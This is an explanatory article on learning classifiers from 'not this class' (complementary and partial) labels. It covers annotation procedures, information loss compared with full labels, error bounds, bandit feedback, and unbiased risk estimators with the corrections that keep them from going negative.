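# Learning from "not this class" feedback when the expert cannot name the right class

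## What does it mean to rule a class out without naming the right one?

Learning from "not this class" feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people label training data by saying which classes an item does not belong to, instead of naming the right one. Researchers count it as part of weakly supervised learning, which studies how to train accurate models on labels that are incomplete, vague or partly wrong. Most of the work is called either complementary-label learning, in which an annotator typically rules out a single class for each item, or partial-label learning, in which the annotator leaves a shortlist that should contain the correct class.

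Suppose a hospital sorts patient records into four fields of diagnosis: cardiovascular, respiratory, neurological and digestive. A cardiologist reads a record that belongs in neurological, but can say only that it is "not cardiovascular". In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use a cardiologist like this to show that an expert who cannot solve a problem may still have reliable information about it.

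### Classifiers, loss and risk

A classifier is a rule that takes an item, here a patient record, and returns one of K classes, here one of K = 4 fields. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the highest-scoring one. Neural networks usually turn the scores into class probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If a model gave the record probabilities of 0.1 for cardiovascular, 0.2 for respiratory, 0.6 for neurological and 0.1 for digestive, it would return "neurological".

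A loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. The zero-one loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. It is hard to optimise because it jumps from one value to the other (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026, *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*), so training relies on smoother substitutes. A common one is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. For the record above, this is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the model had given the neurological field a probability of only 0.1, the loss would have been about 2.30.

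The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on new items, R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], where x is an item, y its true class and L the loss. Nobody can compute this expectation exactly, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over a sample of labelled items.

That average requires y for every item, and "not cardiovascular" does not provide it. We can still check whether the model avoids the excluded class. *Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) defines a loss of this type, which is 0 if the model's answer is among the remaining candidates and 1 otherwise. This loss never exceeds the true zero-one loss, but it can fall well below it. A model that answers "digestive" for the neurological record has a loss of 0, although its true zero-one loss is 1. Much of the theory of learning from exclusions concerns how to get from a computable quantity like this one to the true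 risk.

### From no exclusions to a full answer

A complementary label specifies one class that an item does not belong to, whereas an ordinary label specifies the correct class. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the setting in which an annotator may give the same item several complementary labels. The classes not ruled out form the candidate set, or partial label, which should contain the correct class.

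All of these lie on one scale, which runs from no information about the class to full information. For the patient record it looks like this:

| Fields ruled out | Candidates left | What the annotator has said | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Nothing | Unlabelled item |
| 1 | 3 | Not cardiovascular | Complementary label |
| 2 | 2 | Not cardiovascular, not respiratory | Several complementary labels |
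| 3 | 1 | Not cardiovascular, not respiratory, not digestive | Equivalent to the ordinary label "neurological" |

Ruling out one of K classes leaves K − 1 candidates (99 if there are 100 classes), and ruling out K − 1 identifies the right class. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) observe in *Learning from Complementary Labels* that when K = 2, "not class 1" immediately means class 2. Feng and colleagues allow anywhere from one to K − 1 exclusions. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) also allows zero exclusions, so the same training set can include unlabelled items.

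Three exclusions give an answer only if they all apply to the same record and exactly one of the listed classes is correct. A patient with both heart failure and pneumonia breaks the second condition, since two labels are correct. In *Learning with Multiple Labels*, Jin and Ghahramani distinguish such cases from the ones they study, in which an item has several candidate labels but only one is correct. The list must also be complete. If the patient's illness belongs to none of the four fields, three accurate exclusions will point to a wrong diagnosis.

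### Which wrong class does the annotator rule out?

If the correct field is neurological, an annotator can rule out any of three wrong fields, and what a learner can infer depends on how the annotator chooses among them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, describe this choice with a transition matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each class that an annotator may rule out. Each entry is the probability that the annotator rules out the column's class when the row's class is correct, so each row adds up to 1.

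The simplest version of the table follows from the uniform assumption, under which every wrong class is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Each entry off the diagonal is then 1/(K − 1), which is 1/3 for four fields:

| True field | Cardiovascular ruled out | Respiratory ruled out | Neurological ruled out | Digestive ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Respiratory | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
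| Neurological | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Digestive | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Ishida and colleagues built the first methods for complementary labels on this assumption. It implies that, for a given item, an annotator rules out a class with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1), where p is the probability that the class is correct. If the probabilities in the record above are accurate, annotators will exclude the cardiovascular field with probability (1 − 0.1)/3 = 0.30, the respiratory field with probability 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27, the neurological field with probability 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13 and the digestive field with probability 0.9/3 = 0.30 (own calculation). The field most likely to be correct is the one that annotators exclude least often. A single exclusion reveals little about the class probabilities, but a learner can estimate them from the exclusions over many similar records.

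The zeros on the diagonal express a further assumption that annotators never rule out the true class. This is still a common starting assumption, as in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026). But real annotators make mistakes. For example, a cardiologist might miss an unusual heart condition and wrongly rule it out. *CAVA* (2026), which is about detecting faulty complementary labels, calls such errors diagonal noise because they put positive numbers on the diagonal, and writes their rate as η.

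Yu and colleagues also assume that the excluded class depends only on the item's true class. A textbook stroke and a stroke with symptoms that resemble a heart attack would therefore share the same row of the table, although a doctor would probably be more reluctant to say "not cardiovascular" about the second.

### Three ways of asking

The label "not cardiovascular" can enter a data set in several ways. The record looks the same each time, but the transition matrix depends on how the label was produced.

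When annotators are free to pick any wrong class, their complementary labels tend to be biased, meaning that they rule out some wrong classes more often than others. Yu and colleagues give two reasons. Annotators tend to rule out classes that look unlike the item, so someone who sees a handwritten 3 is more likely to say "not 1" than "not 8". They also tend to rule out classes they know well, so someone who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs will tend to label a photograph of a meerkat "not a monkey". Some wrong classes may never be chosen. Kawamoto and Uchida (2023) note in *Q&A Label Learning* that the wording of the instruction also matters, since asking for the least suitable class and asking for any unsuitable class can yield different labels. The transition matrix, which gives the probability that each class is ruled out for each true class, is not known in advance. Yu and colleagues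 estimate it from a small set of items whose class is certain, for example ten per class.

**The annotator answers "is it class k?" for a class chosen at random.** Ishida and colleagues suggested this procedure for crowdworkers, who can answer a yes/no question faster than they can search a long list. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary label. The uniform assumption follows from the procedure if the answers are correct. With four fields, each is drawn with probability 1/4. For a neurological record, drawing "neurological" gives a "yes". The other three fields give a "no" with total probability 3/4, so each makes up (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 of the "no" answers, as in the table. The calculation is the same for every true class, so the records with a "no" are also a fair sample of all records.

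The question can also cover a random group of classes. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, study the question "is the true class in this subset?" for random subsets of a fixed size m. A share m/K of the answers will be "yes", which leaves m candidate classes, and the rest will be "no", which excludes m classes. With two of the four fields in the question, half the answers are "yes", and either answer leaves two candidates. Su and colleagues caution against treating the "yes" and "no" groups as unrelated data sets, because the same random draw produced both and fixes their proportions. Kawamoto and Uchida also consider the question "which one of these is it?", where the annotator names the class if it is on the list and otherwise rules out the whole list. If the list holds K − 1 classes, every answer identifies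 a single class, so the method becomes ordinary labelling.

The annotator crosses out every implausible class, leaving a candidate set whose size isn't fixed in advance. *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) describes a supervisor who returns a subset of possible classes. Its mathematics requires the chance of receiving a particular subset to be the same for every item, whichever class in the subset is correct. Annotators may well violate this in practice. A doctor will usually eliminate more fields for a clear case than for an obscure one, so the length of the shortlist depends on what the record contains.

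A formula that is exact for one of these procedures can be wrong for another, even if both data sets contain the same kinds of statement. Wang and colleagues write that methods with theoretical guarantees have generally needed either the uniform assumption or some ordinary labels to estimate the transition matrix, and that these conditions often don't hold in practice.

The uniform assumption fails badly if the hospital consults only the cardiologist. Every exclusion in the data will then be "not cardiovascular", whether the patient's illness is respiratory, neurological or digestive. Three rows of the transition matrix are therefore identical, and a model cannot learn to distinguish those three fields from such labels, however many it gets. Uniform exclusions require choosing at random among specialists from all four fields, as Yin and colleagues do in their evaluation of AI systems.

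### Origins and motives

Researchers studied candidate sets before complementary labels. In 2002 Jin and Ghahramani studied training data in which each item has several possible labels, for instance because two assessors disagreed or because someone recorded only a broad category, such as a protein's superfamily. They noted that learning is supervised when each set has one candidate and unsupervised when each set contains all the classes. In 2011 Cour and colleagues studied photographs and television, where a caption or screenplay lists who appears in a picture or scene without saying which face is whose. Such a list rules out everyone it omits, even though nobody wrote it for that purpose. *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem* (Liu and Dietterich, 2014) collects several names for the problem, including "multiple label", "partial label" and "superset label". Ishida and colleagues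 introduced complementary labels in 2017 and recognised that such a label is an extreme case of a candidate set, containing every class except the one ruled out.

Researchers have given two reasons for asking annotators to rule out a class. Ishida and colleagues wanted cheaper labels. Their annotator could find the correct class with enough time, but ruling one out saves the effort of going through a long list. Feng and colleagues mention privacy as a related benefit, since a survey respondent may be more willing to give some wrong answers to an intimate question than the right one.

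The other reason to rule a class out is that the annotator does not know the right one. Grandvalet and Bengio described a physician who can rule out some diseases but cannot identify the illness. Hüllermeier and Beringer, in *Learning from Ambiguously Labeled Examples*, give the example of a protein whose exact function biologists do not know, although they can definitely exclude some alternatives. Yin and colleagues extend the idea to questions that span too many specialisms for any one person to answer.

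The reason for using this feedback affects which methods are available. If the aim is to save money, the hospital can still pay for some ordinary labels, use them to estimate a transition matrix and check the finished classifier against them. If no one knows the answers, those labels may not exist. Questions about random groups of classes are also a problem, because Kawamoto and Uchida assume an annotator who has one class in mind and compares it with the group. The cardiologist has no such class in mind, and so cannot answer "is it respiratory or neurological?"

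## How much information is lost compared with a full label?

Whenever there are more than two classes, a complementary label carries less information than an ordinary label, and the gap widens as classes are added. Information theory can measure the gap in bits for a single label, while learning theory measures it by how many more labels a learner needs to make up for it. The number of extra labels depends on who chooses which class the label refers to and on how much similar items have in common.

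### Bits and mutual information

The answer to a yes/no question gives one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. Learning that an event with probability p has happened gives log2(1/p) bits, so a probability of 1/4 gives 2 bits. The entropy H(Y) of an unknown class Y is the average number of bits gained by learning it. For K equally likely classes, the entropy is log2 K, which is 2 bits for the four fields of diagnosis.

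The mutual information between the true class and a label is the entropy before seeing the label minus the average entropy that remains afterwards:

I(Y; label) = H(Y) − H(Y | label)

A correct ordinary label leaves no uncertainty, so it carries all log2 K bits. A uniform complementary label leaves K − 1 equally likely classes and carries log2 K − log2(K − 1) = log2(K/(K − 1)) bits. With four fields, "not cardiovascular" reduces the entropy from 2 bits to log2 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, a gain of 0.415. The table gives the average for each kind of feedback when all classes are equally likely and all answers are correct (own calculation):

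| Classes (K) | Ordinary label | Uniform complementary label | Answer to "is it class k?", k random | Answer to a half-split question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.415 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.152 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.08 | 1 |

When the K classes are equally likely, an ordinary label carries 4.8 times as much information as a uniform complementary label at K = 4, 22 times as much at K = 10 and 458 times as much at K = 100. Biased complementary labels carry at least as much information as uniform ones, because a correct exclusion always leaves at most K − 1 possible classes.

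Katsura and Uchida (2020), in *Bridging Ordinary-Label Learning and Complementary-Label Learning*, compare ordinary and complementary labels by supposing that someone picks blindly from a list of N candidates, made up of the correct class and N − 1 random others. On average the pick is as good as a label from a process that gives the correct class with probability β = (K − N)/(N(K − 1)) and otherwise draws one of the K classes at random. For an ordinary label, N = 1 and β = 1. For a complementary label, N = K − 1 and β = 1/(K − 1)², which is 1/9 for four classes and 1/81 for ten. But a blind pick loses most of the information in a complementary label, because it no longer shows which class the annotator ruled out. With four classes, the pick carries 0.025 bits, against 0.415 for the exclusion itself (own calculation).

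### What a yes/no question is worth

If "yes" has probability q, the answer to a yes/no question carries q·log2(1/q) + (1 − q)·log2(1/(1 − q)) bits on average. For "is it class k?" with k chosen at random, q is 1/K. With four fields, a quarter of the answers are "yes" and yield 2 bits each, while three quarters are "no" and yield 0.415 bits each. The average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 ≈ 0.81 bits, almost twice the 0.415 bits from a complementary label alone.

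The difference comes from the "yes" answers, which are full labels. They supply 62% of the information at K = 4 and 82% at K = 100, even though only one answer in a hundred is a "yes" at K = 100 (own calculation). A project that keeps only the "no" answers therefore discards most of the information it collected.

A question that splits the classes in half yields more information because both answers are equally likely. Either answer rules out half the classes and yields one bit, the most that a yes/no answer can yield on average. The advantage grows if the annotator answers several questions about the same item. Finding one class among 100 by checking one class at a time takes about 50 questions on average and can take 99. Seven halving questions are always enough, because 2⁷ = 128 is more than 100 (own calculation).

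### Why bits per label do not give the number of labels

A classifier pools evidence from similar items rather than working out each item's class separately, so dividing one bit count by the other does not give the number of labels it needs. Suppose 20 patient records look alike and all belong in neurological. The first ordinary label settles the field for the whole group, and the other 19 add nothing. Twenty uniform exclusions will nearly always settle it too. Each wrong field remains possible after one exclusion with probability 2/3, which partial-label theory calls the ambiguity degree, and after all 20 with probability (2/3)²⁰ ≈ 0.0003. The chance that any of the three wrong fields remains is therefore below 0.1% (own calculation). Counted one by one, the ordinary labels carry 40 bits and the exclusions about 8, but both sets give the learner the same 2 bits about the group.

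The loss matters more when labels are scarce. Suppose a group of examples shares one of K classes, and each exclusion is drawn uniformly from the wrong classes. Ruling out every wrong class then takes (K − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)) exclusions on average, or 5.5 for four classes, while one ordinary label would be enough.

Exclusions also provide less information than ordinary labels when similar items belong to different classes. Suppose 60% of the records in a group are neurological, 20% are respiratory and the rest are divided among the other fields. With ordinary labels, the gap between the two leading fields is 0.4. With uniform exclusions, the two fields have the same exclusion probabilities as in the earlier patient record, 0.133 and 0.267, so the gap shrinks to 0.133. The number of labels needed to detect a gap is proportional to the variance of the difference divided by the square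 of the gap. This is 0.64/0.16 = 4 for ordinary labels and 0.382/0.0178 ≈ 21.5 for exclusions, so detecting the gap takes about 5.4 times as many exclusions as ordinary labels.

The next table extends these calculations to more classes (own calculation):

| Complementary labels needed per ordinary label | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By bits per label | 4.8 | 22 | 458 |
| To settle the class of a group of identical items | 5.5 | 25 | 513 |
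| To separate a 60% class from a 20% class | 5.4 | 17 | 185 |

Bits are a good guide in the second row, where the learner starts with no idea of the class and must rule out every alternative. In the third row, they overestimate the amount of feedback needed for 100 classes by a factor of about 2.5.

*Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* uses bits to derive a limit on accuracy. Its theorem, based on Fano's inequality, puts the error probability of any classifier at no less than

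(H(Y | Ȳ) − I(Y; X) − 1) / log2(K − 1)

where Ȳ is the complementary label and I(Y; X) is the information that the item itself contains about its class. For 100 equally likely classes and uniform exclusions, H(Y | Ȳ) is log2 99 ≈ 6.63 bits. If an image fully determines its class, I(Y; X) is 6.64 bits, the numerator is negative and the theorem allows an error of zero (own calculation). So the small number of bits per label cannot by itself explain why uniform labels have led to only 5 to 7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

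Part of the explanation is the training method, which may use the available information badly. Su and colleagues trained classifiers on answers to "is the true class in this subset?" for random subsets of m out of ten classes. Subsets of three and seven both yield 0.88 bits per answer. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, their uncorrected unbiased risk estimator with one of the loss functions they tested gave 85.9% accuracy for m = 3 but only 40.1% for m = 7. The estimator multiplies the average loss in the "yes" group by m and then subtracts m − 1 times the average loss in the "no" group, so a larger m magnifies the random errors in both averages. When they replaced negative risk estimates with their absolute values, accuracy rose to 91.3% for m = 3 and 88.6% for m = 7. Accuracy for m = 5 was 90.6%, no better than for m = 3, although splitting the classes in half yields more information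 per answer.

When m = 1, the expert is asked "is it class k?", and this estimator gives the "no" group zero weight. It therefore learns nothing from exclusions, although it is still correct on average.

### How published error bounds grow with K

An error bound guarantees that, with high probability, the risk of the trained classifier exceeds the lowest risk in its model family by no more than a stated amount. Ishida and colleagues proved the first such bounds for complementary labels. When the model scores each class against all the rest, their bound is

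R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ 4K(K − 1)·L·ℜₙ + (K − 1)·√(8 ln(2/δ)/n)

Here f̂ is the trained classifier, f* is the best one in the family, n is the number of complementary labels, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. L limits how steeply the loss can change, and ℜₙ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the model family can fit random noise on n items. For linear models with bounded weights, ℜₙ and the whole bound shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which is also the usual rate for ordinary labels.

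With K classes, using complementary labels multiplies the error bound by K − 1. The same proof for ordinary labels gives 4K·L·ℜₙ + √(8 ln(2/δ)/n), without that factor (own derivation). Matching the ordinary-label guarantee takes (K − 1)² times as many complementary labels, or 9 times as many for four classes, 81 for ten and 9,801 for 100.

These multiples are probably too pessimistic. The factor K − 1 comes from the way the risk formula scales up each exclusion, which is easiest to see in the general version in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2019). With the zero-one loss, that formula registers a wrong answer from the model only if the annotator happens to rule out the same class, which has probability 1/(K − 1). It then counts the mistake as K − 1 mistakes, so the average is right, but the variance is roughly K − 1 times as large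 when errors are rare (own calculation). This suggests that about K − 1 times as many labels are needed, in line with the roughly linear growth in the 60%-against-20% example. An upper bound only shows that a certain number of labels is enough, and a better proof or method may lower that number.

Less information is lost when the annotator excludes more classes per item. The complexity term in Feng and colleagues' bound is proportional to K(K − 1)/j for items with j of K classes excluded. With ten classes, this factor falls from 90 for one exclusion to 30 for three and 10 for nine, which amount to a full label. Katsura and Uchida multiply the loss in their risk formula by (K − 1)/(K − N), where N is the number of remaining candidates. With ten classes, this multiplier falls from 9 after one exclusion (N = 9) to 1.8 after five (N = 5).

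An early experiment by Ishida and colleagues shows the same trend. They trained linear classifiers on MNIST handwritten digits, using 500 images per digit with a quarter of them set aside for validation. One of their methods reached 95.2% accuracy on three digits but 57.2% on all ten, even though the ten-digit task had more than three times as many training images. Some of this drop occurs because ten digits are harder to tell apart than three.

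### Bandit feedback: when the learner chooses the class

In multiclass learning with bandit feedback, the learner sees an item, guesses its class and finds out only whether the guess was right. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* that a wrong guess provides exactly a complementary label, which names a class the item does not belong to. The feedback is the same as the answer to "is it class k?", except that the learner chooses k.

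The price of bandit information is the ratio between the learner's error with this feedback and its error with full labels. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) bounds this ratio for online learning, in which items arrive one at a time and the learner must guess a label for each. The results hold even if an adversary picks the items and their correct labels, provided the adversary fixes the labels before the learner guesses. An item may have several correct labels.

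In the realizable case, some rule in the learner's hypothesis class, the set of classifiers it considers, makes no mistakes. Daniely and Halbertal proved that in this case, with K classes, a learner told only "not this class" makes at most 8K ln K times as many mistakes in the worst case as one given full labels. Their algorithm starts by giving the possible rules a total weight of K^(2D), where D, the Littlestone dimension, measures the complexity of the hypothesis class. It guesses the class whose rejection would remove the most weight, so each mistake removes at least 1/(2K) of the remaining weight. The total cannot fall below 1 while a perfect rule remains, so the algorithm makes at most 4D·K·ln K mistakes. A learner with full labels makes at least D/2 mistakes in the worst case, and dividing by that number gives 8K ln K.

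They also found hypothesis classes for which this feedback multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by at least (K − 1)/2, compared with full labels. For ten classes, the upper limit on this factor is 184 and the lower limit for those hypothesis classes is 4.5. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) attributes the K log K bound to Auer and Long in 1999. It credits later work by Long and by Geneson with showing that deterministic learners cannot avoid the logarithm in the worst case, and it proves a similar result for randomized learners.

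In the agnostic case, no rule has to be perfect, and theorists count regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the hypothesis class. Daniely and Halbertal showed that learning from "not this class" feedback instead of full labels then multiplies regret by at most about √K, up to a logarithmic factor. Because regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, a learner with √K times as much regret needs K times as many rounds to reach the same average regret per round (own calculation).

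Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, noticed that the known lower bounds for the agnostic case relied on items with many correct labels. For items with one correct label and a finite class H of candidate rules, they proved that the lowest achievable regret is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of |H| + √T and √(KT log |H|). With full labels it is about √T. For K = 100 and a million rounds, bandit feedback adds little regret if the learner considers up to about 1,000 rules, but beyond about 10,000 rules, regret can be ten times as high as with full labels (own calculation, ignoring logarithms). Twenty on/off settings produce more than a million rules, so neural networks are far beyond the range where bandit feedback adds little regret. However, the bound describes the worst class of each size, and a particular class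 may be easier.

Training a classifier once on a random sample is closer to the usual use of complementary labels. In *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) determined how many examples this setting requires in the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors. This number is proportional to the bandit DS dimension divided by ε, the permitted error rate. The dimension is the total number of alternative classes across items on which the learner's rules can disagree even when the labels of all the other items are known. With full labels, each item counts only once because one label rules out all the alternatives, whereas a wrong guess rules out only one.

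The factor by which bandit feedback is worse than full labels in this setting therefore depends on how many classes are plausible for each item, and ranges from about 1 to about K − 1. Suppose a hospital distinguishes 100 diagnoses, but every rule under consideration assigns a given record to one of the same two. A single "no" then identifies the right one, so bandit feedback loses almost nothing compared with a full label. If all 100 remain plausible for every record, the factor is close to 99.

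Better questions can also reduce the loss. Hutton and colleagues let the learner ask one question per item, whether its class belongs to a subset chosen from a fixed collection. If the learner can only ask about single classes, the difficulty of separating a set of candidates is one less than their number. Other questions can lower this difficulty, but never below log2 of the number of candidates. For 100 candidates, these values are 99 and 6.64. The difficulty affects the number of training examples through a quantity called the query dimension, which replaces the bandit DS dimension. If the available questions can always split the remaining candidates into two parts of comparable size, the number of examples is proportional to the query dimension divided by ε, again up to logarithmic factors. The improvement depends on annotators who can answer questions about groups of classes.

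The most favourable result concerns random samples in the agnostic case. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, gave an algorithm that comes within ε of the best of N rules, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of examples proportional to

(K⁹ + 1/ε²)·log(N/δ)

Full labels require about (1/ε²)·log(N/δ) examples, so as ε approaches zero, "not this class" feedback requires more examples only by a constant factor that does not depend on K. Because of the K⁹ term, this applies only at extreme precision. For four classes, K⁹ is 262,144, and 1/ε² exceeds it only when ε is below 0.002. For ten classes, ε would have to be below about 0.00003. At a tolerance of 1% with ten classes, guessing at random has a far better guarantee. It takes about K/ε² examples, which is 100,000 compared with a billion, before constants and the shared logarithm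 (own calculation).

The algorithm loses little information compared with full labels because it learns from its correct guesses. It first guesses at random and keeps the items it gets right. It uses these to compute which rules to draw its later guesses from, so that the correct class comes up often enough to compare all the rules. In the final step, it gives each wrong guess a weight of zero. It therefore extracts nothing from "not this class" and instead collects full labels more efficiently. This approach cannot work on a data set made up only of exclusions, because no guess in it is ever confirmed as correct.

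## How can a classifier be trained on ruled-out classes alone?

A learner with only statements such as "not cardiovascular" can combine them into an estimate of the true risk and minimise that estimate. Alternatively, it can train a model to predict which class an annotator will rule out, and infer the correct class from the model's predictions. Estimating the risk gives the stronger theoretical guarantee, but predicting exclusions has worked better with neural networks.

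### Estimating the true risk from exclusions

Under the uniform assumption, an annotator rules out a class with probability q = (1 − p)/(K − 1), where p is the probability that the class is correct. Solving for p gives p = 1 − (K − 1)q. The expected loss on an item is the sum, over all classes, of p times the loss for that class. Replacing each p with 1 − (K − 1)q leaves an expression that contains only exclusion probabilities, which the data can supply. This is the unbiased risk estimator that Ishida and colleagues published in 2019. For an item with ruled-out class ȳ, it uses the loss

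L̄(ȳ) = L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) − (K − 1)·L(ȳ)

where L(k) is the loss the model would have if class k were correct.

We can check the formula by averaging L̄ over the K − 1 wrong classes when the true class is y. The sum over all classes is the same whichever wrong class is ruled out. The subtracted terms average to the total loss of the wrong classes, so only L(y) remains.

Suppose K = 4 and a model gives an item the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Its cross-entropy loss is 0.36 for class 1 and 2.30 for each of the others, which sum to 7.26 over the four classes. If class 1 is correct, the annotator rules out class 2, 3 or 4, and the formula gives the true loss each time, 7.26 − 3 × 2.30 = 0.36. If class 2 is correct, the true loss is 2.30, but the formula gives about 6.2 when the annotator rules out class 1 and 0.36 when the annotator rules out class 3 or 4. The average over these three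 possible exclusions is 2.30, the true loss (own calculation).

Ishida and colleagues derived the first version of the estimator in 2017. It worked only for losses whose total over all classes is constant, which means the sum in the formula can be ignored during optimisation. They built such losses by comparing each class with the rest, or the classes in pairs, using a binary loss ℓ that satisfies ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = 1, where z is the score for the right answer. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z) meets this condition, and so does the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1. Both are non-convex, which makes them harder to optimise, and the condition excludes cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks. The 2019 version computes the sum for every item, so it works with any loss and any model.

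The formula estimates the same risk as ordinary labels do, so a project can average the two estimates. Ishida and colleagues tried this in 2017 with K − 1 exclusions for every ordinary label, the ratio that random "is it class k?" questions produce. One task was to classify 25 letters of the alphabet, with 22 ordinary labels and 528 exclusions per letter. A very small neural network reached 11.9% accuracy with the ordinary labels alone, 6.5% with the exclusions alone and 31.0% with both.

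### Why the estimate falls below zero

Suppose the model gives an item the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.099, 0.001) and the annotator has ruled out class 4. The cross-entropy losses for the four classes are 0.36, 1.61, 2.31 and 6.91, which add up to 11.19. The estimated loss is 11.19 − 3 × 6.91 ≈ −9.5, although a real cross-entropy loss cannot be negative.

The estimate is still right on average. If class 1 is correct, ruling out class 2 would have given 6.36 and ruling out class 3 would have given 4.25, and the mean of 6.36, 4.25 and −9.54 is 0.36. But the data set contains only one exclusion for this item, and training reuses it many times, so a flexible network can memorise it and push the probability of class 4 towards zero. Each tenfold cut in that probability lowers the estimate by about (K − 2) × ln 10, which is 4.6 for four classes, 18 for ten and 226 for 100 (own calculation), and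 there is no lower limit. The network also doesn't have to learn which of the remaining classes is correct, since the estimate would still be −9.5 if the network had given the 0.7 to class 2 or class 3.

Ishida and colleagues saw this happen on MNIST. With a linear model, the estimated risk fell below zero after about 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. Accuracy on test images peaked at about the same time and then slowly declined. With a network of one hidden layer with 500 units, the estimate turned negative much sooner and accuracy dropped sharply.

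In *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to giving each image a single fixed exclusion. They trained the same models with ordinary labels, with one fixed exclusion per image, and with a new random exclusion for each image in every epoch. The last two used the same formula, but with fixed exclusions the estimated risk became severely negative, especially for the more flexible models. With new exclusions it fluctuated a good deal but did not stay negative. Redrawing the exclusion requires the true label, so it can help diagnose the problem but can't fix it on real data.

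### Corrections that block negative estimates

The true risk is a sum of K nonnegative terms, one for each class. Each term is the average loss on that class's items, multiplied by the class's share of the data. Ishida and colleagues wrote the exclusion-based estimate in the same form. Its term for class k is the average of L(k) over all items, minus K − 1 times the contribution to that average from items with k ruled out. For the single item above, the terms are 0.36, 1.61, 2.31 and 6.91 − 3 × 6.91 = −13.82. The last term makes the total negative, which is impossible for the true risk.

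Their non-negative correction replaces a negative term with zero. The estimate for the item becomes 0.36 + 1.61 + 2.31 = 4.28, and lowering the probability of class 4 further no longer reduces the estimate through that class's own term. In practice, the algorithm computes the terms on mini-batches, which are small random groups of items processed together.

Setting a term to zero stops the overfitting from getting worse on that batch but does not undo it. Their gradient-ascent correction therefore reverses the training step when any class term falls below a chosen threshold. This raises the negative terms, which in the example restores some of class 4's probability. Wang and colleagues instead use the absolute value of a term that can become negative. A value of −13.82 then counts as a loss of 13.82, so this also discourages large negative values.

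With any of these corrections, the estimator is no longer exactly unbiased. In Ishida and colleagues' 2019 experiments with flexible models, gradient ascent did best for most of training, followed by the non-negative correction and then the uncorrected estimator. With linear models, the three methods performed about equally on the digit and clothing images tested.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, give each part of the estimate a target value instead of correcting the estimate afterwards. If the four fields are equally common and the exclusions uniform, a third of the records labelled "not cardiovascular" are respiratory. A perfect classifier would therefore have a known average loss against the answer "respiratory" in this group, and training penalises losses above or below that value. The method again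 requires symmetric losses, like those of 2017, and the learner has to know or estimate the class proportions.

### Bias and variance in the training steps

Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters. Chou and colleagues argue that accurate gradients matter more for training than an accurate risk estimate. They proved that the gradient of the unbiased risk estimator is also unbiased, because averaging the gradients of several estimates gives the gradient of their average. This holds only on average, so a single gradient can still point in almost any direction.

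In the four-class example, the gradient from a single exclusion can differ greatly from the ordinary one. The network converts its raw scores into the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy gradient for the four scores with an ordinary label is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of class 1 and lowers the others. With "not class 4" and the unbiased estimator, the gradient is (−0.3, −0.9, −0.9, 2.1), so a training step raises the scores of classes 2 and 3, which are both wrong, three times as much as the score of class 1. The gradient matches the ordinary one only when averaged over all three possible exclusions.

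The squared distance between the two gradients is 0² + 1² + 1² + 2² = 6. For K classes, it is (K − 1)(K − 2), which is 72 for ten classes and 9,702 for 100 (own calculation). This distance does not depend on the model's probabilities, so the noise does not shrink as the model improves.

Chou and colleagues measured these errors during real training. At each stage they compared the gradient from one fixed exclusion, the average gradient over all possible exclusions and the gradient from the ordinary label. They updated the model only with the ordinary gradient, so that earlier mistakes could not distort the comparison. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the gradients' directions matched. For the unbiased estimator, the average gradient had the same direction as the ordinary one, but the gradient from a single exclusion differed greatly from it.

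They also split the mean squared error of the gradient into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

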